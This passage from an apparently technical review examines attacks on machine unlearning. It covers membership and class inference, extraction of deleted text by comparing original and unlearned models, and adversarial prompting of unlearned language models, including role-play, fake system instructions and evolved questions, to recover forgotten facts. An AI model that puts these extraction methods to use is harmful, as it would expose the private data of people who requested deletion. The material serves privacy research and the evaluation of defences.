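In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker has an item $x$ and the class probabilities that the two models give for it, $p_o(x)$ from the original and $p_u(x)$ from the unlearned model. If the developer deleted $x$, these should differ more than they would for an unrelated item. The attacker doesn't know in advance how much more, and uses shadow models to find out:

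1. Train a shadow original model on part of the shadow dataset.
2. Remove one item and retrain, which gives a shadow unlearned model. Repeat this for other items.
3. Query each pair of shadow models with the item removed between them, and label the result "deleted". Query them with an item that neither was trained on, and label the result "not deleted".
4. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two kinds of result apart, then apply it to the real models' answers about $x$.

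The classifier can take the two sets of probabilities side by side, or only the difference between them. Using both sets worked better when the target model had overfitted, meaning it was much more accurate on its training data than on new data. Using the difference worked better for models that had not overfitted. Sorting the classes by probability first helped in both cases.

In the main tests, the developer trained each model on 5,000 items, deleted one item, and retrained from scratch. The table compares the attack with an ordinary membership attack that uses only the original model. As before, an AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing.

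| Target model | Data | Accuracy gap, training minus new data | AUC, original only | AUC, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Adult (income) | 0.019 | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression | Insta-NY (nine classes) | 0.069 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST (digits) | 0.003 | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 0.383 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.465 | 0.630 | 0.881 |

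In the top two rows, the original models revealed nothing about who was in the training data, but deleting a record with the most thorough method available exposed that record. Chen and colleagues suggest that a decision tree is vulnerable because removing one record can change the tree's structure.

They also conclude that the attack's success is relatively independent of overfitting, which holds for the trees but not for the neural networks. Of the six networks they tested, the three with an accuracy gap below 0.03 gave an AUC between 0.506 and 0.513, and for the other three the AUC rose with the gap. This is probably because the randomness of retraining, which also hindered the attacks on weights, can hide a single deletion unless the network had memorised the item.

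The attacker needs little knowledge of the target. Logistic regression shadow models trained on New York data detected deletions from a decision tree trained on Los Angeles data with an AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.944 when the shadow models matched the target's architecture and data source. On the income data, five shadow original models with 1,000 items each worked about as well as larger collections. For these simple models, having the original model's outputs mattered far more than knowing its architecture or the exact source of its data.

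Developers can make detection harder by processing deletions in batches. For logistic regression, the attack's AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when the developer removed ten items (0.2% of the data) together. Missing updates between the two queries has a similar effect, because the change in the model's answers then reflects every deletion made in that time. The attack was also weaker against SISA, which averages the answers of several sub-models and so reduces the influence of any one item.

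The label-only defence mentioned earlier works against this attack because one deletion rarely changes the model's top answer. But the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues that needs only labels. The attacker perturbs the item and compares how the two models label the altered versions. This takes much more computation, so hiding the probabilities still helps, but it doesn't guarantee protection.

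### Exposing the data that remains

A deletion can also reveal something about people who never asked for one. When Chen and colleagues deleted a single record and tested the retained ones, the AUC stayed below 0.6. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, report a much larger effect when the attacker requests the deletion of 5% of the training data. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training and unlearning procedures, and scores each image $x$ with correct label $y$ by the change in the model's confidence:

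$$\Delta(x, y) = p_u(y \mid x) - p_o(y \mid x).$$

Both models have memorised the retained images, so their confidence hardly changes on those, but it changes more on images that neither has seen. The attacker uses shadow models to estimate the typical spread of $\Delta$ for each group, then assigns each image to the group that its $\Delta$ fits better.

With a ResNet-18 and full retraining, the attack correctly identified whether a CIFAR-10 image was training data 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same procedure using only one model's confidence reached 84% with the original model and 86% with the retrained one. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, accuracy was 82% with both models and 70% with either one alone.

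The CIFAR-10 result probably overstates the danger. After retraining without 5% of the data, the ResNet-18's accuracy on new images fell from 81% to 67%. Removing so little data shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so the two training runs presumably differed in some other way, which would also make confidence on unseen images change more. The SVHN models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, so their result is easier to trust.

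Even there, the deletion may not explain the whole gain. Two networks trained separately on the same data will usually agree about images they memorised and disagree more about images they have never seen, so some of the improvement could come from having any second model. Retraining without deleting anything would be a useful control. The attacker must also have contributed much of the training data to make such a request. The attack still worked well with 2.5% of the images deleted, but that is a lot for a single user to have contributed.

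### Inferring the deleted class

In Hu and colleagues' cloud-service scenario, an ordinary customer sees only class probabilities but can still try to work out which class the deleted images came from. The class can be sensitive too, since in a face-recognition model where each class is a person, it identifies who asked to be forgotten.

The customer has no training data, so they make their own test images, called probes. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the original model gives the chosen class a probability above 99.9%. Without the weights they can't compute a gradient directly, so they estimate it by changing the input slightly and watching the output. They make $m$ such probes for every class and save them. After the update, they query the unlearned model with the same probes and calculate the average loss of confidence for each class $c$:

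$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_o(c \mid x_i) - p_u(c \mid x_i)\big).$$

The attacker infers that the unlearned data came from the class with the largest $\beta_c$, since a model that has unlearned examples of cats should become less confident about inputs it used to classify as cats.

To test the attack, the team fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on 512 images from STL-10, about 50 from each of ten classes. They then deleted images from one class at a time and counted how many of the ten classes the attack identified correctly.

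| Share of the class deleted | Probes per class | Correct after approximate unlearning | Correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (5 images) | 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 10% (5 images) | 5 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 5 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The approximate method is again a single gradient step against the deleted images and their label, so it isn't surprising that confidence in that class falls. Retraining includes no step against the deleted images. The attack's score of 3 of 10 against retraining for small deletions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because random guessing would do at least as well about 7% of the time. The attack answered "class 4" in six of those ten trials, and in eight of ten with fewer probes, probably because the model's confidence on the class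 4 probes fell after almost any retraining. An attacker could correct for this by measuring how much confidence on each class's probes normally changes, but that would require shadow models or a history of earlier updates.

When the developer deleted images from several classes at once, the attacker named the classes with the largest drops. This got two of three right in one test and four of five in another. Picking five of the ten classes at random would get half of them right on average, so the second result is less impressive than it sounds. The attacker must also know how many classes to name.

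### Detecting deleted text

In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) extend membership inference to language models. In their simplest attack, TULA-MI, the attacker submits a text to the original and unlearned models and receives one score from each, such as the loss. If the score changes by more than a threshold, the attacker concludes that the developer deleted the text. They also reconstruct texts from both models' weights.

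The tests used Pythia-1.4b, a language model fine-tuned to guess whether a comment's writer was young or old. GPT-4-based agents had written the comments, so the model could not have seen them earlier. For 64 audited texts, the table shows how many deleted texts the attacker correctly identified on average while making only one mistake. Each score is a function of $p$, the probability the model gives to the correct label.

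| Score | Retraining | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, $p$ | 4.6 | 14.3 |
| Loss, $-\log p$ | 27.6 | 4.7 |
| Log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 4.5 | 18.2 |

Du and colleagues conclude that retraining is more vulnerable than approximate unlearning in this setting. That is true if the attacker uses the best score for each method, but the best score for one method was among the worst for the other. An attacker who has $p$ can calculate all three scores, but one who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the text and has no deleted examples to practise on may well choose badly. The table therefore shows what a lucky or well-informed attacker could do with very limited access.

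In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker has access to logits, the architecture and an auxiliary dataset similar to the training data. The attacker trains shadow models for each target text, some with the text included and then unlearned, and some without it. The attacker then trains a classifier on the logits from before and after unlearning and the difference between them. This attack identified over 18% of the deleted texts with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Although that is a small share, the attack can still harm the people whose texts it identifies.

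All of this concerns classifiers, which Du and colleagues chose because membership is poorly defined for models that generate text. Near-copies of a passage are common, so it's unclear when a model should count as having seen it.

### Extracting deleted text

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, try to recover the deleted wording itself. Their attacker can get logits from both models and knows how each deleted text begins. In most tests, the attacker has the first half of a sentence. In a more realistic case, the attacker might have the opening lines of a medical record, which give the patient's name, date of birth and date of visit.

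#### The guided distribution

A language model produces text one token at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Let $p_o$ and $p_u$ be these probabilities in the original and unlearned models, and let $q$ be the true distribution of the forgotten text, which the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues treat the original model as the unlearned model after some extra training on the forget set. They assume that this training moved its predictions part of the way towards $q$:

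$$p_o \propto p_u^{\,1-\lambda}\, q^{\lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

A small $\lambda$ means that the original model had only begun to absorb the forgotten text, and $\lambda = 1$ means that it reproduces $q$ exactly. Taking logarithms, solving for $q$ and writing $w = 1/\lambda$ gives, apart from a constant,

$$\log q = \log p_u + w\,(\log p_o - \log p_u).$$

With $w = 0$ this is the unlearned model's prediction, and with $w = 1$ it is the original's. Values above 1 continue past the original in the same direction, which exaggerates whatever the unlearning took away. An equivalent form, $q \propto p_o^{\,w} / p_u^{\,w-1}$, is easier to calculate by hand. Here is an example with three possible tokens and $w = 2$:

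| Token | $p_o$ | $p_u$ | $p_o^2 / p_u$ | Estimated $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The original model on its own would choose token 1. But token 1 is a natural continuation even for a model that never saw the deleted text, while token 2 became half as likely after the deletion. The combination therefore chooses token 2. In this example, the choice switches from token 1 to token 2 at about $w = 1.25$.

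The formula can go badly wrong for rare tokens. Suppose there were a fourth token with a probability of $10^{-6}$ in the original model and $10^{-12}$ in the unlearned one. Its score would be $(10^{-6})^2 / 10^{-12} = 1$, which beats token 2, although both models consider it nonsense. Wu and colleagues therefore add a filter that keeps a token $v$ only if

$$p_o(v) \ge \gamma \max_{v'} p_o(v').$$

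They set $\gamma = 10^{-5}$, so the cut-off in the example is $0.5 \times 10^{-5}$, which excludes the fourth token. A much stricter filter would defeat the purpose, because with $\gamma = 1$ only the original model's most probable token passes.

After choosing a token, the attacker adds it to the text, asks both models for new logits and repeats the calculation.

#### How much it recovers

The team fine-tuned two models, Phi-1.5 and the larger Llama2-7B, on each of three collections: BBC news articles from MUSE, questions and answers about invented authors from TOFU, and general biology papers from the WMDP project. They then fine-tuned the same starting models again, leaving out a tenth of the data. This is exact unlearning only for the fine-tuning stage, since the models' earlier training stayed the same.

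The table gives the share of deleted texts that each approach recovered exactly. A recovery counts as exact if every word of the true continuation appears in the right order.

| Data | Model | Unlearned model alone | Original model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
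| TOFU | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP biology | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP biology | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Comparing the outputs of the original and unlearned models always recovered more texts than using the original model alone, and for Phi-1.5 on MUSE it more than doubled the recovery rate. For Llama2-7B, however, most of the recovered texts could be recovered from the original model alone. On MUSE, the original model was enough to recover 38.4% of the texts, and comparing it with the unlearned model added 5.4 percentage points.

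Wu and colleagues say that unlearning can increase the leakage of the data it was meant to remove. If an attacker already has the original Llama2-7B, releasing the unlearned version raises recovery on MUSE from 38.4% to 43.8%. But recovery falls from 38.4% to 1.3% for an attacker who has only the unlearned version. This reduction is much larger than the increase, so a developer deciding whether to unlearn should probably give it more weight, unless most of the likely attackers already have the original model.

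The team also generated 1,000 artificial medical records and deleted 100 of them. Given each patient's name and dates, the original model reproduced 14% of the deleted records exactly, and both models together reproduced 21%. The model was trained on the records 11 times, compared with two or three times in the main experiments, so it had more opportunity to memorise them.

Having some of the training data also helps. The existing extraction method Ethicist uses known training texts to learn a prompt that draws out other memorised texts. With half of the retain set, it recovered 7.3% of the deleted TOFU answers from the original Phi-1.5, hardly more than the 7.0% without it. Combined with the two-model attack, it raised recovery from 12.0% to 15.3%.

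#### Choosing the guidance scale

The best value of $w$ fell as the number of training epochs rose, which follows from the assumption behind the formula. More epochs bring the original model's predictions closer to the forgotten text, so $\lambda$ rises towards 1 and $w = 1/\lambda$ falls towards 1. The attacker must amplify the faint signal from a text the model has barely memorised, but if the model has memorised the text completely, a large $w$ would only distort a prediction that was already right. The attack's advantage over the original model shrank with more epochs for the same reason.

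Wu and colleagues used $w = 2$ for Phi-1.5 and $w = 1.4$ for Llama2-7B in the main tests. They chose these values after trying several on MUSE and comparing the outputs with the true text, which a real attacker wouldn't have, so the MUSE results are somewhat optimistic. However, the same values also worked on TOFU and the biology papers, which suggests that an attacker could get some benefit from a reasonable guess.

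An attacker could also choose $w$ by better means than guessing. Someone who asked for their own record to be deleted knows its wording, so they could try several values of $w$ on it and use the best one on other people's records from the same update. An attacker who knows the training recipe could fine-tune a pair of shadow models and tune $w$ on those. An attacker with neither advantage could test the original model on texts that were probably in its training data, and choose a smaller $w$ if it completes them easily. None of these approaches requires the text the attacker is trying to recover, though nobody has shown how close they would come to the best value of $w$.

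#### Approximate unlearning and defences

The attack gained much less when the developer used approximate unlearning instead of retraining. For Phi-1.5 on TOFU, the original model alone recovered 7.0% of the texts. Adding the unlearned model raised this to between 7.3% and 9.0% across six approximate methods, compared with 12.0% after retraining. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the damage approximate unlearning does to the model. Five of the six methods roughly halved the model's score on retained data, so its answers changed for many reasons unrelated to the deleted text. The remaining method, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data, did the least damage and allowed the most extraction.

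That explanation is plausible, but the attack on approximate methods used $w = 1.2$, while the result for retraining came from the main experiment, which used $w = 2$. In the three-token example, $w = 1.2$ is too small to change the choice from token 1 to token 2. Weaker guidance may therefore account for part of the smaller gain, and a test with $w$ tuned separately for each method would show how much.

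The team tried two defences. Mixing unrelated text into the retraining data lowered recovery only slightly, even when there was ten times as much of it as deleted text. Adding noise to the training steps worked better, but by the time it had cut recovery to roughly what an attacker could get from the original model alone, the retrained model had lost nearly everything it had learned from fine-tuning. Even a perfect defence couldn't push recovery below that level, because an attacker who has the original model can ignore the new one. To prevent the remaining recovery, a developer would have to stop the original model from memorising the texts or keep the attacker from accessing it.

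### Whether attackers can hold the original model

As the first section described, Sui and colleagues and *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* question whether attackers can access the original model. Wu and colleagues, however, point out that users of open-weight models often keep earlier versions, and that attackers may have saved logits from a previous extraction attempt. Xue and colleagues argue that people who request a deletion need access to the model before and after it to check that it happened. A company that hosts the model, as in Hu and colleagues' scenario, receives both versions.

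The argument about overwriting has little evidence behind it. *Label Leakage Attacks* states that compliance typically requires overwriting, but cites no rule that requires it. The paper also makes the attack by Chen and colleagues look harder than it is, by saying that it needs the original model's parameters when it needs only answers to queries.

When attackers can only query a model, the dispute is about what they can save before unlearning, which varies between attacks.

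| Attack | What the attacker must save | Must the attacker choose targets in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership, Chen and colleagues | The original's probabilities for each item of interest | Yes |
| Membership, Du and colleagues (scores only) | One score for each text of interest | Yes |
| Deleted class, Hu and colleagues | About 100 probes and their probabilities, for ten classes | No |
| Text extraction, Wu and colleagues | The original's logits at every step of the extraction | Yes, by their opening words |

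The membership attacks take little preparation if the attacker already has someone in mind. An employer curious about one job applicant needs only one saved answer. The class attack takes more queries to set up, but the same probes work whatever the developer deletes later, so an attacker could prepare them for any model that seems worth watching. People who request a deletion have an advantage because they know an update is coming and can collect the answers they need just before it.

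Saved logits are much less useful for extracting text. An attacker who ran an ordinary extraction on the original model has logits for the text that the model produced. The two-model attack improves on that text only by choosing a different token somewhere, and the attacker has no saved logits for what follows that token. In the three-token example, the saved run continued from token 1, but the attack needs to continue from token 2.

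The attacker could save several branches in advance, but the number of branches multiplies with every token. A less demanding option is to save complete candidate texts with their logits and use the unlearned model to choose among them, although this can only find a text that was saved. Wu and colleagues had both models available throughout text generation in their experiments, so their results don't measure what an attacker with saved logits could achieve. They acknowledge that attackers may fail to save enough outputs.

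The extraction results therefore apply mainly to people who have the original weights, such as a hosting company or anyone who downloaded an open-weight model before the update. Those attackers could also compare the weights directly. For hosted models, the sceptics are right about the large group of people who become interested only after the deletion, because they have no saved answers and can query only the unlearned model.

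## Questioning the unlearned model without its weights

An attacker with no saved answers can still question the unlearned model and read its replies, which is all that most users of a hosted model can do. A better-equipped attacker could also train their own model on the replies. Several teams have extracted supposedly forgotten facts from language models just by asking questions. It is harder to say how much they recovered, because the scoring often doesn't separate lucky guesses from retained knowledge.

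### Why a model can pass the test and still leak

Many unlearning methods train the model to give a lower probability to each answer in a list of questions and answers. Evaluators then usually test the model with the same questions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that the main benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP, all use fixed questions, whereas an attacker can keep looking for one that works.

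The simplest thing an attacker can do is ask again. Deployed models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, but most tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. If unlearning pushes the true answer into second place, greedy decoding won't show it. A model that gives the true answer with probability $p$ will give it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

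$$1 - (1-p)^k,$$

so an answer that appears 1% of the time has a 72% chance of turning up within 128 attempts.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how often an automatic check found that at least one of the model's replies implied the correct answer. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) penalises the forgotten answers relative to a reference model, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of it.

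| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 64% | 89% |
| GradDiff | 26% | 57% | 84% |
| NPO | 21% | 48% | 75% |
| BLUR-NPO | 11% | 31% | 55% |
| Retrained | 17% | 38% | 62% |

The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, but its score also rises, reaching 62% by guessing. The rise that Reisizadeh and colleagues treat as leakage can therefore also come from guessing. Repeated sampling does reveal something about NPO, whose lead over the retrained model grew from 4 percentage points with one reply to 12 with 128, but most of NPO's 75% score is no better than guesswork.

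A provider can limit this attack by letting the model sample only the most probable tokens. When the team restricted sampling to the top tokens that together made up 20% of the probability, asking again hardly helped the attacker.

Changing the question can recover unlearned knowledge even with greedy decoding. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that emphasises key words in the question, though it uses the original model to find them. An attacker can also ask about related facts. A model that no longer names a woman's employer may still name her office building and her colleagues. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that such connections can substantially weaken unlearning.

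A model's score also depends on the format of the answer. In November 2026, Anthropic tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Some scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Fourteen of the models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. An attacker can't make this comparison on a service that returns only text.

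### The Microsoft and University of Massachusetts study

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compares standard test scores with attack results for the same models. The study reached a wider audience in November through Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on TOFU's 4,000 questions about 200 fictional authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods steer the model through its input without changing its weights. Their scores fell almost to zero as the forget set grew, so the team attacked only the other four. The attacks covered two forgotten authors, with 20 questions each, and used only the models' text replies, although the team had the weights.

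The main standard score, *forget quality*, measures how closely the unlearned model's behaviour on the forget set matches a retrained model's. TOFU defines it as the p-value of a statistical test, so a score of 0.999 means that the test found no sign of a difference between the two models, not that the model forgot 99.9% of the data. With 40 questions, the test could easily miss a difference.

A second language model wrote the attack questions in eight styles, including role-play, appeals to authority, fake system instructions, hypothetical scenarios, multiple choice and unfinished text to complete. When an attempt failed, the second model rewrote the question and tried again. A third model compared each reply with the true answer and gave the reply a leakage score from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

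| Method | Forget quality | Average attack success | Least successful style | Most successful style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – | – |

SimNPO is a simplified NPO, and AltPO also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, disrupts the model's internal representation of the forgotten material. The highest attack success rate, 84.3%, was against RMU, which had a forget quality of only 0.765, although the paper's abstract mentions that rate alongside forget quality above 0.91. The three methods with high forget quality lowered attack success by 12 to 15 percentage points compared with no unlearning.

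These success rates depend on a lenient threshold. The paper prints ten replies that one of the researchers checked by hand. In one, the model said it had no details about the author, and this scored 0.150. Another wrongly credited the author with a series of programming manuals and scored 0.189, so a reply that reveals nothing can come very close to counting as a success. Of the seven replies that did count, two were wrong, including one that made up occupations for an author's parents and scored 0.739. A correct disclosure scored 0.190 and counted as a failure. The team picked the ten replies for variety, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of a few points between methods.

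Guessing could explain some correct replies here too. In the paper's main example, a SimNPO model output that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. Other replies are much harder to explain as guesses and clearly show that some of the data survived. The AltPO model gave the name of the French literary prize that this fictional author had won, and the NPO model reproduced a long sentence about the other author's parents word for word.

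To find out how much, the team would have needed to attack a retrained model in the same way. The unlearned models' scores on the unmodified questions would also help. The "direct" style, which changes the question very little, succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so clever wording may account for less of the gap than the paper suggests.

The team also translated the questions into seven other languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This is weak evidence that other languages are safe. The team asked plain questions without retries and used a different measure, counting a reply as a leak if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3. TOFU's answers are in English, and the team doesn't mention translating them. If they compared Arabic replies with English answers, even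 a correct reply would have scored close to zero. They also give no figures for the original model in these languages, and a model that learned the facts in English might have struggled to answer in Hindi even before unlearning.

### Evolving the questions

Gupta and colleagues adapted their attack from *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which treats the search for a good question as a kind of evolution. An attacking model writes many versions of the original question, the unlearned model answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The attack keeps the versions whose answers score highest, rewrites them and repeats the process. It tries up to 4,220 versions of each question over five rounds.

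This judge is much stricter. It requires the specific content of the true answer, and it failed replies with scores around 0.8. The table shows the share of 400 TOFU questions for which each approach obtained the answer from a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Original question, asked once | 1,000 samples, no feedback | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0% | 45.3% | 60.0% |
| NPO | 4.8% | 18.8% | 36.3% |
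| AltPO | 1.5% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| RMU | 0.3% | 1.8% | 16.5% |
| GradDiff | 0.0% | 1.8% | 8.3% |

REBEL had about four times as many attempts as the sampling baseline, but this probably doesn't explain most of its advantage. Going from 500 to 1,000 samples added only 4 percentage points for SimNPO and 1 for NPO.

Of the four methods that both teams attacked, RMU leaked the least in one study and the most in the Microsoft study. The models, forget sets and judges all differed, so it is unclear which ranking would hold elsewhere. Standard scores don't show which method leaks more, either. Rybak and colleagues found that NPO and SimNPO had broadly similar standard scores on both TOFU and WMDP, but SimNPO leaked more on TOFU and NPO leaked more on WMDP.

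On 100 biology questions from WMDP, REBEL raised the success rate from 21–32% to 31–93%, depending on the unlearning method. These numbers are harder to interpret because the attacking model is given the correct option and the probability of each of the four options, and it keeps rewriting the question until the correct one is the most probable. Enough rewriting may produce a different question that happens to suit that option, and this seems to have happened in at least one published example. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn more generally, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, that some recovery tests give the model substantial new information. Running the same search towards each wrong option would be a good control. The search can't always produce the chosen answer, since it reached only 33% against SimNPO, but a good deal of the 93% may reflect steering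 towards the correct option rather than recovered knowledge.

The attacking model also has the true answer on TOFU. It is instructed not to put the answer in the question, but sometimes does. In one published example, the evolved question names the city that the unlearned model was supposed to have forgotten. The unlearned model had already given the city in reply to the original question, so this was a real leak, but including the answer in other questions could inflate the results.

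### Finding out what the developer removed

All of these attackers already know which question to ask. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker might find that question. In its example, a clinical assistant has unlearned the connection between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers other questions about the patient but refuses the one about HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the connection.

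Their attack, Targeted Active Search, relies on the fact that some unlearning methods leave the model refusing questions about the forgotten material. It works as follows:

1. Collect names and question patterns, such as "Where was this person born?", from questions known not to be in the forget set.
2. Try a broad range of combinations and score each reply by how much it resembles a refusal.
3. Ask more about the names that attract refusals, then compare the leading candidates on the same set of questions.
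4. Put the identified name into every pattern and keep the questions that the model refuses.

The attack models how suspicious each name is with a Beta distribution, whose parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both start at 1. A refusal raises $\alpha$, an ordinary answer raises $\beta$, and the average suspicion is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If every reply counted equally, a name with four refusals out of five would average $5/7$, or 0.71, and a name with no refusals out of five would average $1/7$, or 0.14. The real attack gives refusals extra weight because they are rare. To choose the next question, the attack draws a random value from each name's distribution and takes the highest, so it still sometimes asks about names it has barely tried. It chooses question patterns the same way, and a pattern that produces refusals for every name loses influence.

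The team tested three models and three unlearning methods on TOFU and two other synthetic datasets, with one forgotten name or pair of names at a time.

| Collection | Candidates | Questions asked | Correct name or pair identified | Forgotten questions found | Reported questions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 71 names | 500 | 100% | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 552 ordered pairs | 1,000 | 100% | 95% | 66% |
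| TOFU | 223 names | 5,000 | 100% | 87% | 58% |

A question counts as found if another language model classifies it as being on the same topic as a forgotten question, so the attacker learns roughly what the developer removed but not the exact wording.

Au and colleagues say that the attack needs up to 99.7% fewer questions than trying every combination of name and pattern. That figure compares 2,488 questions, with early stopping, to about 804,000 combinations of 223 names and 3,606 patterns on TOFU. Most of the saving comes from removing duplicates, because most of the patterns are paraphrases of each other and the attack first reduces them to 30. Trying every name with all 30 would take 6,690 questions, so the search itself saves about 63%.

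The attack works even when unlearning hides the answers well. On PISTOL, NPO models gave replies that shared no words with the forgotten answers, yet the attack found 96% of the forgotten questions. It had more trouble when the developer removed two names at once. It always ranked both names above the others, but in some runs it estimated the wrong number of removed names.

The biggest limitation is that the attacker needs a list of candidates that includes the forgotten name. FUMA, an earlier attack that Mou describes, identified forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy. Au and colleagues say their attack differs because the attacker receives no list containing the target. However, they assume that every forgotten name also appears in the retained questions, so the attacker's own list always includes it. Against a real service, the attacker would have to supply a list, which is easy for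 an employer with 200 job applicants and much harder for someone who doesn't know whom the deletion concerned. Real services also refuse questions for many other reasons, such as safety rules or a general policy on private individuals, and a policy that covered everyone on the list could hide the forgotten name.

### What the attacker must know beforehand

None of the attacks in the table requires the attacker to know the model's architecture, training settings or unlearning method, but they do require other kinds of knowledge.

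| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the service must return |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, Reisizadeh and colleagues | The question, and some way to recognise the true answer | Text |
| Ranking full answers, Anthropic | The question and the possible answers | Probabilities |
| Eight styles of question, Gupta and colleagues | The question, and the true answer for scoring | Text |
| REBEL on TOFU, Rybak and colleagues | The question, and the true answer for writing and scoring | Text |
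| REBEL on WMDP, Rybak and colleagues | The question, the options and the correct option | Probabilities |
| Targeted Active Search, Au and colleagues | A list of names that includes the target, and typical question patterns | Text |

The true answer is usually what a real attacker is trying to get. Researchers who score responses against it can show that some question leaks it, but an attacker would have to find that question another way. They could practise on facts they already know, such as their own deleted record, and reuse whatever wording worked. The Microsoft results give this approach some support, since appeals to authority alone succeeded on at least 82.5% of the questions for every method, although the scorer's feedback guided the retries.

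The attacker would then have to decide which replies to believe, and the invented occupations in the Microsoft study read as fluently as the real facts. Asking several times and taking the most common reply might help, but a model can repeat the same wrong answer. The decision is much easier if the attacker can check the answer elsewhere, such as by trying a password or looking up an address, but they may have no way to confirm a claim about someone's health.

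## The membership recall attack in its closed-source and open-source versions

An attacker who has only the unlearned model can also use its answers to train another model. Sui and colleagues do this with image classifiers to recover the correct labels of deleted images. They run the attack in closed-source and open-source versions. Neither version uses the original model, so comparing them should show how much an attacker gains from the weights, although some other settings also differ.

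### How the attack works

The attacker starts with a pool of unlabelled images, which in the experiments combines the forgotten images with the dataset's ordinary test images. The attacker also trains a second model, the *student*, on the unlearned model's answers. Because the unlearned model mislabels many of the forgotten images, the attack borrows techniques for learning from data with wrong labels. It alternates between an imitation step and a selection step.

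For imitation, the attacker blends random pairs of images from the pool,

$$\tilde x = \beta_x x_1 + (1-\beta_x)\, x_2,$$

and asks both models for their class probabilities, $p_u(\tilde x)$ from the unlearned model and $p_s(\tilde x)$ from the student. The student then trains to match a mixture of the two:

$$\tilde y = \beta_y\, p_u(\tilde x) + (1-\beta_y)\, p_s(\tilde x).$$

In the first epoch $\beta_y = 1$, so the student copies the unlearned model. After that, $\beta_y$ is random and averages one half, so the student learns partly from its own predictions. The image weight $\beta_x$ is drawn from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, so about two-thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image.

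The selection step shows the unlearned model the original images it has forgotten, even though Sui and colleagues say they blend images to avoid doing so. The blending probably helps because it makes a student less likely to memorise wrong labels.

For selection, both models give probabilities for every unblended image in the pool. The attack multiplies them to get a score for each image $x$ and class $c$:

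$$s_c(x) = p_u(c \mid x)\; p_s(c \mid x).$$

(It first adds a small constant to each probability, so that a zero from one model can't rule out a class.) For each class, it takes the $K$ images with the highest scores, labels them as that class, and trains the student on them. With $N$ images in the pool and $C$ classes,

$$K = \lceil \tau N / C \rceil,$$

where the attacker chooses the selection fraction $\tau$.

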